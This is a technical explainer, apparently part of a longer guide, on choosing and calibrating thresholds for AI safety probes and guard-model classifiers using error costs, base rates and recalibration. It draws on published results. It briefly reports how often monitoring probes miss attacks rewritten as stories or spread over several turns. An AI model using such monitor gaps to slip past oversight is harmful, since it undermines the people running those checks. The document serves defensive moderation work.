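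### The threshold that two costs imply

Let $p$ be the calibrated probability that an exchange violates the policy. The miss cost $M$ is the harm of passing a violation, and the false-block cost $F$ is the harm of blocking permitted content. A system that can also send doubtful cases for review needs two thresholds, but the simpler choice between passing and blocking shows how the costs work. Passing has an expected cost of $pM$ and blocking has one of $(1-p)F$, so blocking is cheaper when

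$$(1-p)F < pM, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. It is 50% only when the two errors are equally bad.

Elkan (2001) sets out this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that a cost can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Only the ratio of $M$ to $F$ affects the decision, so a developer can set $F$ to 1 and express every other harm as a number of false blocks. When the ratio is high, the right decision is often to block something that is probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

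Each cost is the difference between two outcomes for the same exchange. $F$ is how much worse it is to block a permitted exchange than to pass it. A team doubles $F$ by mistake if it counts the lost answer as a cost of blocking and again as a gain from passing.

Similarly, $M$ covers only the harm that blocking would prevent. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They estimate that 95% of women with ovarian cancer die or become severely ill if the cancer is not detected, compared with 15% if it is. Detection therefore lowers that risk by 80 percentage points. Unnecessary surgery causes severe complications in 5% of cases, so the threshold for operating is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. In a content policy, blocking a list of attackers' tools prevents little harm if the user can find the same list with a search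 engine. If blocking prevents only half of the harm, $M$ halves and a low threshold nearly doubles.

### Severity and frequency

The rule can also apply to the evidence in the score, separately from how common violations are. Let $b$ be the base rate and $L$ the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the score is for violating content than for permitted content. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = L \cdot \frac{b}{1-b}$$

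Blocking is cheaper when the left-hand side exceeds $F/M$, which means

$$L > \frac{F(1-b)}{Mb}$$

| Miss cost, in false blocks | Block when $p$ exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed if 0.2% of traffic violates | If 0.02% violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 125 | 1,250 |
| 16 | 5.9% | 31 | 312 |
| 99 | 1% | 5 | 50 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 5 |

A violation that is ten times rarer needs evidence about ten times as strong, unless it is also ten times as harmful. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, describe costs and base rates as interchangeable, because doubling the share of violations has the same effect as doubling the miss cost. A severe tier therefore should not always have a lower score threshold than a mild one, since severe violations are usually rarer and their lower base rate can cancel out their higher miss cost.

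The base rate should enter the calculation only once. If the developer has calibrated $p$ on live traffic, $p$ already reflects how rare violations are, and the threshold $F/(F+M)$ needs no adjustment for the base rate. The likelihood-ratio form is for scores that don't yet include the live base rate, such as scores from a probe trained on equal numbers of violating and permitted examples.

One entry in the table is below 1. With a miss cost of 999 and a base rate of 0.2%, the rule blocks some exchanges whose scores are more typical of permitted content. At that base rate, blocking all traffic has a lower expected cost than passing all of it once the miss cost exceeds 499 false blocks. A developer who gets this result should check the costs again. If they are right, it may be sensible to withdraw the feature or restrict who can use it.

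### Exchanges that could belong to several tiers

The rule so far uses one miss cost for all violations, but the tiers differ in how harmful violations are and in which action is right. The invented policy doesn't block tiers 1 and 2, so its owners must think that blocking a crude insult does more harm than passing it. If a cost estimate contradicts this, either the estimate or the policy is wrong.

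Let $G_k$ be the harm that blocking prevents in tier $k$ minus the harm that blocking does, with tier 0 for permitted content. If $p_k$ is the probability of each tier, blocking is better than passing when

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} p_k G_k > 0$$

Suppose the values of $G_k$ are −1, −0.8, −0.5, 20 and 200, and an ordinal probe gives two exchanges the same 90% chance of violating the policy. The first exchange has probabilities of 0.10, 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05. Its probability-weighted sum of $G_k$ is 12.4, of which 10 comes from the 5% chance of tier 4. The second has probabilities of 0.10, 0.80, 0.10, 0 and 0. Its sum is −0.79, so the system should pass it.

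A developer with a single probe for "tier 3 or above" can use an average miss cost instead. If nine in ten of those violations are tier 3, the average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38, and the threshold is about 1/39, or 2.6%. The average becomes outdated if the mix of tiers changes.

### Estimating costs without a price

The rule uses only ratios, so policy owners don't need to estimate the harm of a credible threat in money or injuries, which few of them could do. People can often compare two harms that they can't quantify.

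Tier numbers make poor error costs. Using 1 to 4 would treat a credible threat of violence as only four times as bad as a crude insult. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, measured how much such scales can understate differences in severity. They asked 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 kinds of harmful content on Facebook. For each kind, participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They also rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale. In the United States, child exploitation imagery was 1.88 times as severe as engagement abuse (which includes clickbait) on the five-point scale, but almost 15 times as severe when measured in money.

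In all eight countries, the money-based severity grew roughly exponentially from the mildest kind of content to the worst. This supports giving each tier a cost several times that of the tier below, such as 1, 5, 25 and 125, instead of adding the same amount each time. The survey is weaker evidence for any particular multiple. Jiang and colleagues changed the ratios when they capped the highest 5% of answers and rescaled each person's answers to a common range. Fines also reflect blame, not just harm, and the participants compared kinds of content, not tiers within a category.

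Ratios between tiers don't show how any tier compares with a false block. The most direct way to find out is to ask how many false blocks one prevented violation is worth. Wynants and colleagues suggest asking doctors for the largest and smallest number of unnecessary operations they would accept to find one cancer. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. When the numbers are small, it matters whether the question asks about all procedures or only unnecessary ones. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious cancer. One of the ten finds the cancer, so the doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies, and a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

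Vickers and colleagues also describe finding the threshold by working inwards from both extremes. Nobody would do the biopsy at a risk of 1% and everybody would at 99%, so the questioner tries risks in between until the doctor hesitates. A policy owner could do the same with batches of 100 similar exchanges, asking whether it would be right to block all 100 if one were a credible threat, and then if five were. The question has to name the action, because the answer depends on it. Wynants and colleagues note that invasive surgery needs a higher threshold than a scan. Likewise, blocking an exchange needs a higher threshold than showing the user a warning.

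If a threshold $t$ already exists, the developer can work backwards to the ratio that it implies:

$$\frac{M}{F} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* applies the same calculation to a proposed 7.5% threshold for prescribing statins, which implies a ratio of about 12 to 1.

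With a probe, this works only if $t$ is a calibrated probability. Suppose a developer trains a probe on equal numbers of violating and permitted examples and blocks scores above 0.9. A score of 0.9 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9, so if only 0.2% of live traffic violates the policy, the probability of a violation at that score is about 1.8%. The threshold therefore implies that a miss is about 55 times as bad as a false block, whereas a calibrated threshold of 0.9 would imply that a false block is nine times as bad as a miss.

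Error counts at two thresholds give a rough answer without calibration. In the earlier harassment example, lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 adds 898 false positives and catches 60 more violations, or about 15 false positives for each one. Anyone who prefers 0.5 must think preventing one violation is worth at least 15 false blocks. The average over all flags at 0.5 is only about six false positives per violation, which understates how many false positives the lower threshold adds for each extra violation it catches.

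### Choosing between costs, budgets and detection targets

When the scores rank exchanges well but aren't calibrated, the developer can search for the threshold $\tau$ that minimises the average cost on labelled data:

$$C(\tau) = M\,b\,\text{miss}(\tau) + F\,(1-b)\,\text{fpr}(\tau)$$

Here $\text{miss}(\tau)$ and $\text{fpr}(\tau)$ are the miss rate and false positive rate at threshold $\tau$. Ling and Sheng call this kind of search empirical thresholding. It suits categories where the policy owners can defend a cost ratio, the team has a fair estimate of the base rate, and the harm from both kinds of error adds up case by case.

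A false-positive budget limits the share of permitted traffic that the probe may flag, for example to 0.1%, and the threshold is set to catch as many violations as possible within that limit. This is the better choice when the limit is real, such as when reviewers can read only so many cases or a product would lose its users above a certain rate of wrong refusals. The budget is also easy to check because almost all traffic is permitted, so a random sample gives a good estimate of the false positive rate even if it contains no violations.

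The drawback is that the budget's implied cost ratio changes with the base rate. Suppose the threshold falls at a likelihood ratio of 50. If 0.2% of traffic is in violation, the developer is treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false block. If violations become ten times rarer and the budget stays the same, the implied ratio becomes 100, even though the developer's view of the harm hasn't changed. Budgets also add up across categories, so ten categories with a budget of 0.1% each could together block up to 1% of permitted traffic.

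A minimum detection rate makes sense when a regulator or a company's own safety commitment has already fixed how many violations may get through, or when one miss could be catastrophic and any estimate of the harm would be a guess. This approach needs many labelled violations of the kind that people will send. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attacks but 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. A developer who promised to detect 90% of attacks after testing only on the short ones would have fallen well below that rate on the stories.

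These methods can also be combined. A developer might require 95% detection for tier 4, cap false positives across the whole policy, and minimise error cost within those limits. If no threshold meets both limits, the developer needs a better classifier or a review stage.

Purely statistical criteria are a poor substitute for explicit error costs because they imply costs that nobody has chosen. Minimising the number of wrong classifications, for example, treats missed cancers and false alarms as equally bad. For the ovarian cancer model, this criterion gave a threshold of 31%, which caught 88% of cancers. The cost-based threshold of 6% caught 98%, but the share of healthy patients correctly classified fell from 85% to 61%.

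Maximising F1, a common way to tune text classifiers, has a similar effect. F1 is twice the number of violations caught, divided by the sum of all violations and all flags. Flagging one more exchange adds $2p$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if $p$ is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.84 the cut-off is 42%, which treats a miss as only about 1.4 times as bad as a false block. That ratio may be reasonable for crude insults, but it is too low for ransomware.

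When people dispute the ratio, the developer can check whether the dispute affects the choice of threshold. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and colleagues explain, scores a threshold by its net benefit, which here is the number of violations caught minus $F/M$ times the number of false positives. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false block, the harassment probe scores about 120 at a threshold of 0.5 and 105 at 0.9. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the scores are about 70 and 100. A team that disagrees about whether the ratio is 20 or 100 can therefore choose 0.5 over 0.9 without resolving the dispute. *The continuous net benefit* extends this method by averaging a model's benefit over a distribution of plausible thresholds.

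### How Google DeepMind weighted the errors

Kramár and colleagues' paper on Gemini's cyber-misuse probes is one of the few to explain the reasoning behind its thresholds. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on "hard negatives", which are harmless requests about cybersecurity. They wanted almost never to flag an ordinary request but accepted occasional flags on harmless security questions. They also give rarity as a reason, writing that "true negatives are very rare", though they must mean real attacks.

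The weight of 2 had no effect on the thresholds. The data used to choose them contained only ordinary short requests and short attacks, so the search balanced only the weights of 50 and 5. The hard negatives counted only in the overall score on the test data. The thresholds were therefore chosen without considering how often the probe flags security questions. A developer who wants to protect security professionals needs to include their requests in the data used to set the threshold.

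An earlier version of the weighting gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The team raised it to 5 because the miss rates were extremely high. The paper reports results for both versions, and these are the figures for the selected probe:

| Error rate | Miss weight 5 | Miss weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| False positives, harmless security questions | 6.71% | 2.01% |
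| False positives, very long harmless inputs | 1.23% | 0.37% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.58% | 16.71% |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 26.25% | 39.38% |
| Misses, attacks in very long inputs | 3.03% | 9.96% |
| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 42.46% | 69.61% |

The threshold may not explain all of these differences. For each type of probe, the researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error. The two columns may therefore describe different trained versions.

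A weight of 50 against 5 seems to treat false positives as the worse error. But the weights apply to rates, and there are far more permitted requests than attacks. Comparing them with the formula for average cost gives the ratio for individual cases:

$$\frac{M}{F} = \frac{w_{\text{miss}}}{w_{\text{fpr}}} \cdot \frac{1-b}{b}$$

Kramár and colleagues don't give a base rate. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, their final weights of 5 and 50 imply that one missed attack is as bad as about 100 false positives, and their earlier weights imply about 20. If only one request in 10,000 is an attack, these figures rise to about 1,000 and 200. The rule flags a request when its likelihood ratio exceeds 10 with the final weights and 50 with the earlier ones.

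The results fit this calculation. Among a million requests with 1,000 attacks, the operating point for the final weights misses about 86 attacks and flags about 7,000 harmless requests. The point for the earlier weights misses about 167 and flags about 2,100. Moving from the earlier point to the final one catches 81 more attacks but adds about 4,900 false positives, or about 60 for each additional attack caught. This is an improvement if a miss is as bad as 100 false positives, but not if it is only as bad as 20.

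The weights also affected which classifier ranked first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, has no adjustable threshold, so its error rates are the same in both sets of results. It had the lowest weighted error when misses had a weight of 5, but came eighth when they had a weight of 1. A plain attention probe, which learns how much each token should count, came third under the earlier weighting even though it missed 92% of the attacks in very long inputs. A ranking by a single weighted error is therefore of little use to a developer who would weight the errors differently.

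The team had also tried hard limits on false positive rates, but found them confusing because the measure jumped whenever a result crossed a limit. These jumps are a problem when comparing many experimental probes, but matter less when a developer is setting one threshold on a finished probe.

### Several thresholds, one decision

When the system blocks an exchange, the user doesn't care which category triggered the block. If any category can block an exchange, the errors that matter are those of the combined decision, and thresholds that look right individually can work badly together.

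Son, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, studied this problem with ordinary content classifiers, not probes. Their method tunes all the thresholds at once to catch as many violations as possible while keeping precision above a target. It first replaces each score with its rank among all the scores for that category, so that categories with different score distributions are comparable. It then adjusts the thresholds in small steps. A threshold normally switches abruptly from 0 to 1, which gives no indication of which way to move it, so the method uses a smooth curve near the threshold to work out each step. Its loss is

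$$\mathcal{L} = -\text{recall} + \alpha \max(\text{target precision} - \text{precision},\ 0)$$

where a large $\alpha$ makes falling short of the target expensive. The search takes a few seconds and doesn't retrain any classifier.

The researchers tested it on Korean hate speech in nine categories. The table gives the share of harmful items caught when a flag in any category counts as a flag overall.

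| Method | 90% precision | 95% precision | 97.5% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for every category | 90.7% | Target not met | Target not met |
| Each category tuned in turn | 67.3% | 48.8% | 32.2% |
| Joint tuning, best setting | 94.4% | 85.1% | 74.5% |
| One classifier trained for the whole policy | 90.7% | 86.9% | 78.6% |

Tuning one category at a time probably did badly because it made every category meet a target that only the combined decision had to meet. Suppose one category produces 900 flags, of which 95% are right, and a rarer one produces 100, of which 60% are right. Together, 91.5% of the flags are right, which meets a 90% target. To reach 90% on its own, the rarer category would need a much higher threshold and would miss most of its violations.

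Son and colleagues also tested joint tuning on 23,596 items from Azar, a social app, with ten categories and a decision rule written by moderation experts. At 98.5% precision, joint tuning caught 6.5% more in relative terms than thresholds set by the experts. The gains may be smaller in practice because the researchers appear to have tuned and measured on the same items in the hate speech test, and because they compared against a shared threshold fixed at 0.5 rather than the best shared value.

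The more serious problem for a policy with severity tiers is that recall counts every violation equally, so the search would select thresholds that catch two more crude insults even if they miss one more credible threat. Replacing recall with the total harm prevented, calculated from each tier's miss cost, fixes this.

It also offers a way to set $F$ when nobody can agree on it. Suppose the policy owners have agreed on the relative miss costs, and the company has a false-positive budget for the whole policy. The developer can start with a low $F$, calculate each category's threshold from $F(1-b)/(Mb)$, and count the false positives, then raise $F$, which raises every threshold, until the total fits the budget. At that point, allowing one more false positive would prevent about the same amount of harm in any category, so moving some of the budget between categories would gain nothing. Giving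 each category a separate 0.1% budget doesn't equalize the harm prevented in this way.

Even well-chosen thresholds lose information when the system applies them separately. If a miss is as harmful as 16 false blocks in each of three categories, every threshold is 5.9%, and an exchange with a 4% chance of violating each one passes. But its expected harm is 3 × 0.04 × 16, or 1.92 false blocks, so blocking it would be less harmful. A developer with calibrated scores can add the expected harms and compare the total with $F$.

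Thresholds can also vary from item to item. *RAPT* (Jayawardena, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2026) adjusted them by looking up similar labelled documents. This worked better than a fixed threshold for each label, although the task was sorting business documents. In moderation, adjusting thresholds this way would make it harder to explain why one exchange passed and a similar one didn't.

### Value judgements behind the numbers

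Choosing the 50 in $M = 50F$ is a moral decision about how much inconvenience to harmless users is acceptable to protect someone else, though the notation can make it look like a technical setting. Most of the people affected will never see the number. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) observe in *CoPE* that even when a moderation system's categories are public, the severity data used to set its thresholds is often secret.

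Vickers and colleagues point out that nobody can use a risk model to make decisions without some threshold, and every threshold on a probability implies a ratio of error costs. If the policy owners don't state that ratio, the engineer who sets the threshold chooses it for them, and critics have no stated ratio to dispute.

Meta's 2025 moderation changes illustrate the trade-off between mistaken removals and missed violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The company then relied more on user reports for less severe violations, and mistakes in the United States fell by half. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argued that this was partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports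 that violent content, bullying and harassment increased over the same period. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the changes that reduced mistakes.

Outsiders can infer only a little about the ratio Meta now uses. According to figures quoted by Social Media Today, more than 90% of removals on Facebook in the third quarter were correct. A removal right at the threshold is less certain than the average one, so if the average were exactly 90% and Meta used a single threshold, it would be treating a wrong removal as at most nine times as bad as a miss. The true ratio could be far lower, and it surely differs between categories. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta says it plans to keep mistakes down while newer systems catch more of the severe violations. A better classifier can reduce both kinds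 of error, but someone still has to choose its threshold.

A single ratio may also be wrong for a service with users in many countries. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, no two of the eight countries ranked the 66 kinds of content in the same order. For depictions of self-injury, the highest and lowest rankings were 45 places apart. Countries agreed most about the worst and mildest kinds, so disputes over error costs are most likely in the middle tiers.

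The cost rule also assumes that harms to different people can be added together, which not everyone accepts. Someone might believe that no number of prevented insults justifies refusing help to a person in crisis. A developer can respect that view by setting a separate limit on false blocks for people who ask for help, then choosing the lowest-cost thresholds that meet it.

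## Making scores comparable across categories with different base rates

The cost rule compares a probability with a threshold, but a probe's raw score is rarely an accurate probability for live traffic. A harassment probe and a weapons probe can both return 0.99 when the exchange scored for harassment has about a 50% chance of being a violation and the one scored for weapons almost certainly isn't one. The developer has to put both scores on the same scale before applying the rule.

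### The same error rates at two base rates

Suppose two probes each detect 95% of violations and flag 1% of permitted content. One covers a category that makes up 1 in 100 exchanges, and the other covers a category that makes up 1 in 100,000. At base rate $b$, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95\,b}{0.95\,b + 0.01\,(1-b)}$$

| In a million exchanges | Base rate 1 in 100 | Base rate 1 in 100,000 |
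|---|---|---|
| Violations | 10,000 | 10 |
| Violations flagged | 9,500 | 9.5 |
| Permitted exchanges flagged | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 0.095% |

About half of the first probe's flags are right, compared with one in 1,050 of the second's. A flag is equally strong evidence in both cases, because it multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.95/0.01, or 95. The odds rise from 1:99 to 95:99, or about even, in the common category, and from 1:99,999 to 95:99,999 in the rare one.

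The second probe would need a false positive rate of about 0.001% for half of its flags to be right at the same detection rate. A developer would have to score hundreds of thousands of permitted exchanges to see more than a few errors at that rate.

### Correcting for balanced training data

Violations are so rare in traffic that developers usually train a probe on roughly equal numbers of violating and permitted examples. The resulting score is, at best, the probability of a violation if half of all traffic violated the policy. It overstates the probability in any category where violations are rarer.

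The correction applies the earlier form of Bayes' rule twice, once to the training data and once to live traffic. If $s$ is the score and the probe has learned the training data well, then

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = L\cdot\frac{b_{\text{train}}}{1-b_{\text{train}}}, \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = L\cdot\frac{b_{\text{live}}}{1-b_{\text{live}}}$$

Taking logarithms and subtracting the first equation from the second removes $L$:

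$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{s}{1-s} - \log\frac{b_{\text{train}}}{1-b_{\text{train}}} + \log\frac{b_{\text{live}}}{1-b_{\text{live}}}$$

The middle term is zero for a probe trained on balanced data. The table shows what such a probe's scores mean at three live base rates.

| Score | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
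| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 1% |

The middle term matters when the training set isn't balanced. If 20% of the training examples were violations and the live base rate is 0.2%, a score of 0.9 corresponds to about a 6.7% probability of a violation, compared with the 1.8% worked out earlier for balanced data.

Some developers keep an unbalanced training set but give the rarer class more weight. The probes in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which look for temporal conflicts in what a model knows, use weights that make the two classes count equally. Such weights inflate the scores just as balanced data does, so the developer should set $b_{\text{train}}$ to 50% regardless of the training set's actual mix.

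The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every exchange in a category. This changes how their scores compare with scores in other categories, but keeps the ranking of exchanges within the category the same.

It also assumes that only the mix of violating and permitted content has changed, but live traffic often differs in other ways. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts and set its threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of 200 harmless instructions. With Llama 2 as the monitored model, the same threshold flagged 19.8% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users. The threshold was imprecise because it depended on about ten of the curated prompts, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold rise.

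Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found a larger problem on harder prompts. Probes trained on one set of safe and unsafe prompts flagged 29% to 42% of 1,319 benign but harmful-sounding prompts from another source. No base-rate formula could have predicted either result, because the permitted content had changed, so the developer needs labelled examples from live traffic.

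### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all use labelled exchanges held out from the probe's training. The first two methods start by converting each score to log-odds, $z = \log\frac{s}{1-s}$.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number $T$:

$$p = \sigma(z/T)$$

The developer chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on the labelled sample, using the same loss that trained the probe. A $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. For example, a $T$ of 2 turns 0.99 into 0.91. But temperature scaling can't correct for base rates, even with a separate $T$ for each category. In a category with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a balanced probe's score of 0.5 should become 0.001. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, though, and dividing zero by any $T$ leaves the score at 0.5.

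Platt scaling adds a shift:

$$p = \sigma(az + c)$$

The developer fits $a$ and $c$ together by logistic regression. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, temperature scaling is the special case with no shift. The base-rate correction is another, with $a = 1$ and $c$ calculated from the two base rates. With $a = 0.5$ and $c = -5$, a score of 0.99 becomes 6.3%, whereas a temperature of 2 alone would give 91%. Platt scaling can correct a category's offset if the labelled sample has the same proportion of violations as live traffic. If the developer fits it on a sample with extra violations, $c$ reflects that sample's base rate and still needs the base-rate correction.

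Isotonic regression assumes no formula. It sorts the labelled exchanges by score, starts with 1 for each violation and 0 for each permitted exchange, and averages neighbouring values wherever they decrease as the score rises. Suppose six exchanges score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95, and the third, fifth and sixth are violations. The starting values are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third is higher than the fourth, so both become 0.5, giving 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

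This method can correct an offset and any other distortion that preserves the order of the scores. Its weakness is that it can base a probability on very few exchanges, as in the example, where two earlier exchanges would give a new one scoring 0.9 a probability of 100%. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* had only 19 positive calibration examples for one model. It describes the isotonic fit as high-variance and reports the resulting probabilities only descriptively.

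| Method | What the developer estimates | Repairs overconfidence | Repairs a category's offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | Two base rates | No | Yes, if only the base rate has changed |
| Temperature scaling | One number | Yes | No |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | A value for each step | Yes | Yes, with enough violations |

None of these methods makes a probe better at separating violations from permitted content or guarantees its error rates. *ConformalGuard* (2026) notes that neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression guarantees the false positive rate at a chosen threshold, so the developer still has to measure it. The paper also found that language models used as classifiers may return only a handful of distinct scores, and rescaling can't separate exchanges with the same score.

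A constant offset in a classifier's scores can sometimes account for most of its errors. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small language model that scored the same one of two answers higher in every case, so it was right 50% of the time. The gap between the two scores still ranked the cases well. Subtracting one constant from the gap raised accuracy to 81%, and Platt scaling did no better. Choosing the constant so that the share of each answer matched the known base rate also gave 81%, without fitting anything to labels. The constant carried over only partly to other phrasings of the prompt.

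### Measuring calibration

Most studies report expected calibration error. The researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

A calibration error of 10 points means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. Researchers commonly treat an error below 5 points as good. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) warns that the figure depends on how the researcher draws the bins. A low error on one dataset also doesn't guarantee that it will stay low if the data change.

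The measure is particularly weak for rare categories. If 0.2% of traffic violates a category, a probe that returns 0.002 for every exchange is perfectly calibrated but detects nothing. Now suppose that 0.1% of traffic scores around 0.95 and only a tenth of those exchanges are violations. A threshold in that range would be badly wrong, yet these exchanges add less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall calibration error. A developer should check calibration among exchanges that score near the thresholds, where it affects decisions.

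### How well calibrated activation probes are

No study appears to have measured calibration for separate policy categories at live base rates. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) is the closest detailed test. Its probes predict whether a medical answer is correct. The researchers tested four language models on four styles of writing and recalibrated the probes for each of the 16 combinations with about 100 examples.

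The average calibration error was 34.1 points for the raw scores, 23.4 after isotonic regression and 13.5 after Platt scaling. Mishra and colleagues think isotonic regression did worse because it overfitted the small sample. Even after Platt scaling, only one combination in 16 had an error below 5 points.

Base rates can't explain the high raw error, because half of the answers were correct in both training and test data. A more likely cause is that each probe had thousands of weights but only about 800 training examples, so it could separate those examples almost perfectly, which pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. The base-rate correction alone would not fix such scores.

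Other probes have done much better. In a small analysis, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports errors of at most 1 point on four kinds of text. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes its safety probes as reasonably well calibrated. It also found that a more complex probe was almost 10% more accurate than a linear one on private information and social stereotypes, with smaller gains in other categories. An average over categories can therefore hide the ones where a linear probe performs badly.

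Probe scores can also be too low rather than overconfident. On most of their datasets, the probes of McKenzie and colleagues underestimated how often GPT-4o judged a conversation to be high-stakes. Calibration was worst on mental health conversations and on a medical dataset with few examples in each bin. A temperature above 1 would not correct scores that are too low throughout, because scores below 0.5 would stay below 0.5.

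### Guard models

There is more evidence on guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 public benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4 points, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4. Several guards made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9 points, so a guard can classify well without producing usable probabilities.

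Liu and colleagues also tried three fixes in their audit, with mixed results. One was to fit a temperature on one benchmark and use it on the others, which lowered the first Llama Guard's average error on prompts from 28.5 to 26.3 points but raised MD-Judge's on responses from 11.4 to 14.5. Another, contextual calibration, measures how a guard classifies an empty input and removes that bias from its other predictions. It helped most guards on prompts but nearly tripled MD-Judge's error on responses.

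Batch calibration estimates a model's bias from its average prediction on unlabelled data. On a benchmark made up only of harmful prompts, it raised Llama Guard 3's error from 7.6 to 24.9 points. The method treats a skewed average as bias to remove, but here the average was skewed because every prompt was harmful. Live traffic is just as skewed toward harmless content, so a developer who adjusts scores with unlabelled data has to supply the right base rate.

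Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared general-purpose models with guard models on the same items. The benchmark draws about 200 items from each of seven existing safety datasets, roughly half harmful and half benign. The items cover prompts, conversations, moral judgements and statements about social groups. Each model either flags an item or leaves it, and Hu takes the model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to the two options.

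All six general-purpose models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were overconfident. Their calibration errors ranged from 12.6 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 36.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items and tested it on the other half, over 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama and cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. At a temperature of 9, a stated confidence of 99% becomes 62%.

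Temperature scaling changed no decisions, because the cut-off was 50% and scaling leaves every item on the same side of it. Llama still flagged 85% of benign items, and OLMo still missed 54% of harmful ones. Llama's raw confidence was off by 3 points on harmful items and by 73 points on benign ones. This looks largely like an offset, so shifting the scores or raising the threshold would address it more directly than temperature scaling.

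The temperatures also apply only to data in which half the items are harmful. If a model gives an item a recalibrated probability of 60% on such data and the live base rate is 0.2%, the probability that the item is harmful in live use is about 0.3%.

The four dedicated guards flagged fewer benign items than the average general-purpose model. On benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, their calibration error averaged 13 points, compared with 20.5 for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

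Temperature scaling matters more when the threshold isn't 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, explain that an item's score can move from 0.2 to 0.4 without changing its label at a threshold of 0.5, but the same move changes its label at 0.25. A developer who recalibrates therefore has to reset every threshold other than 0.5. In their tests, scaling lowered the calibration error of the smaller Llama Guard 3 from 28.7 to 18.1 points but raised that of a Granite Guardian model from 4.7 to 5.6.

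Even the highest temperature the researchers allowed reduced ShieldGemma 9B's calibration error only from 48.4 to 38.5 points. The model was right on just 48% of items, so a far higher temperature could have made the error small by giving every item a probability near 50%, but those probabilities would have been little use for setting a threshold.

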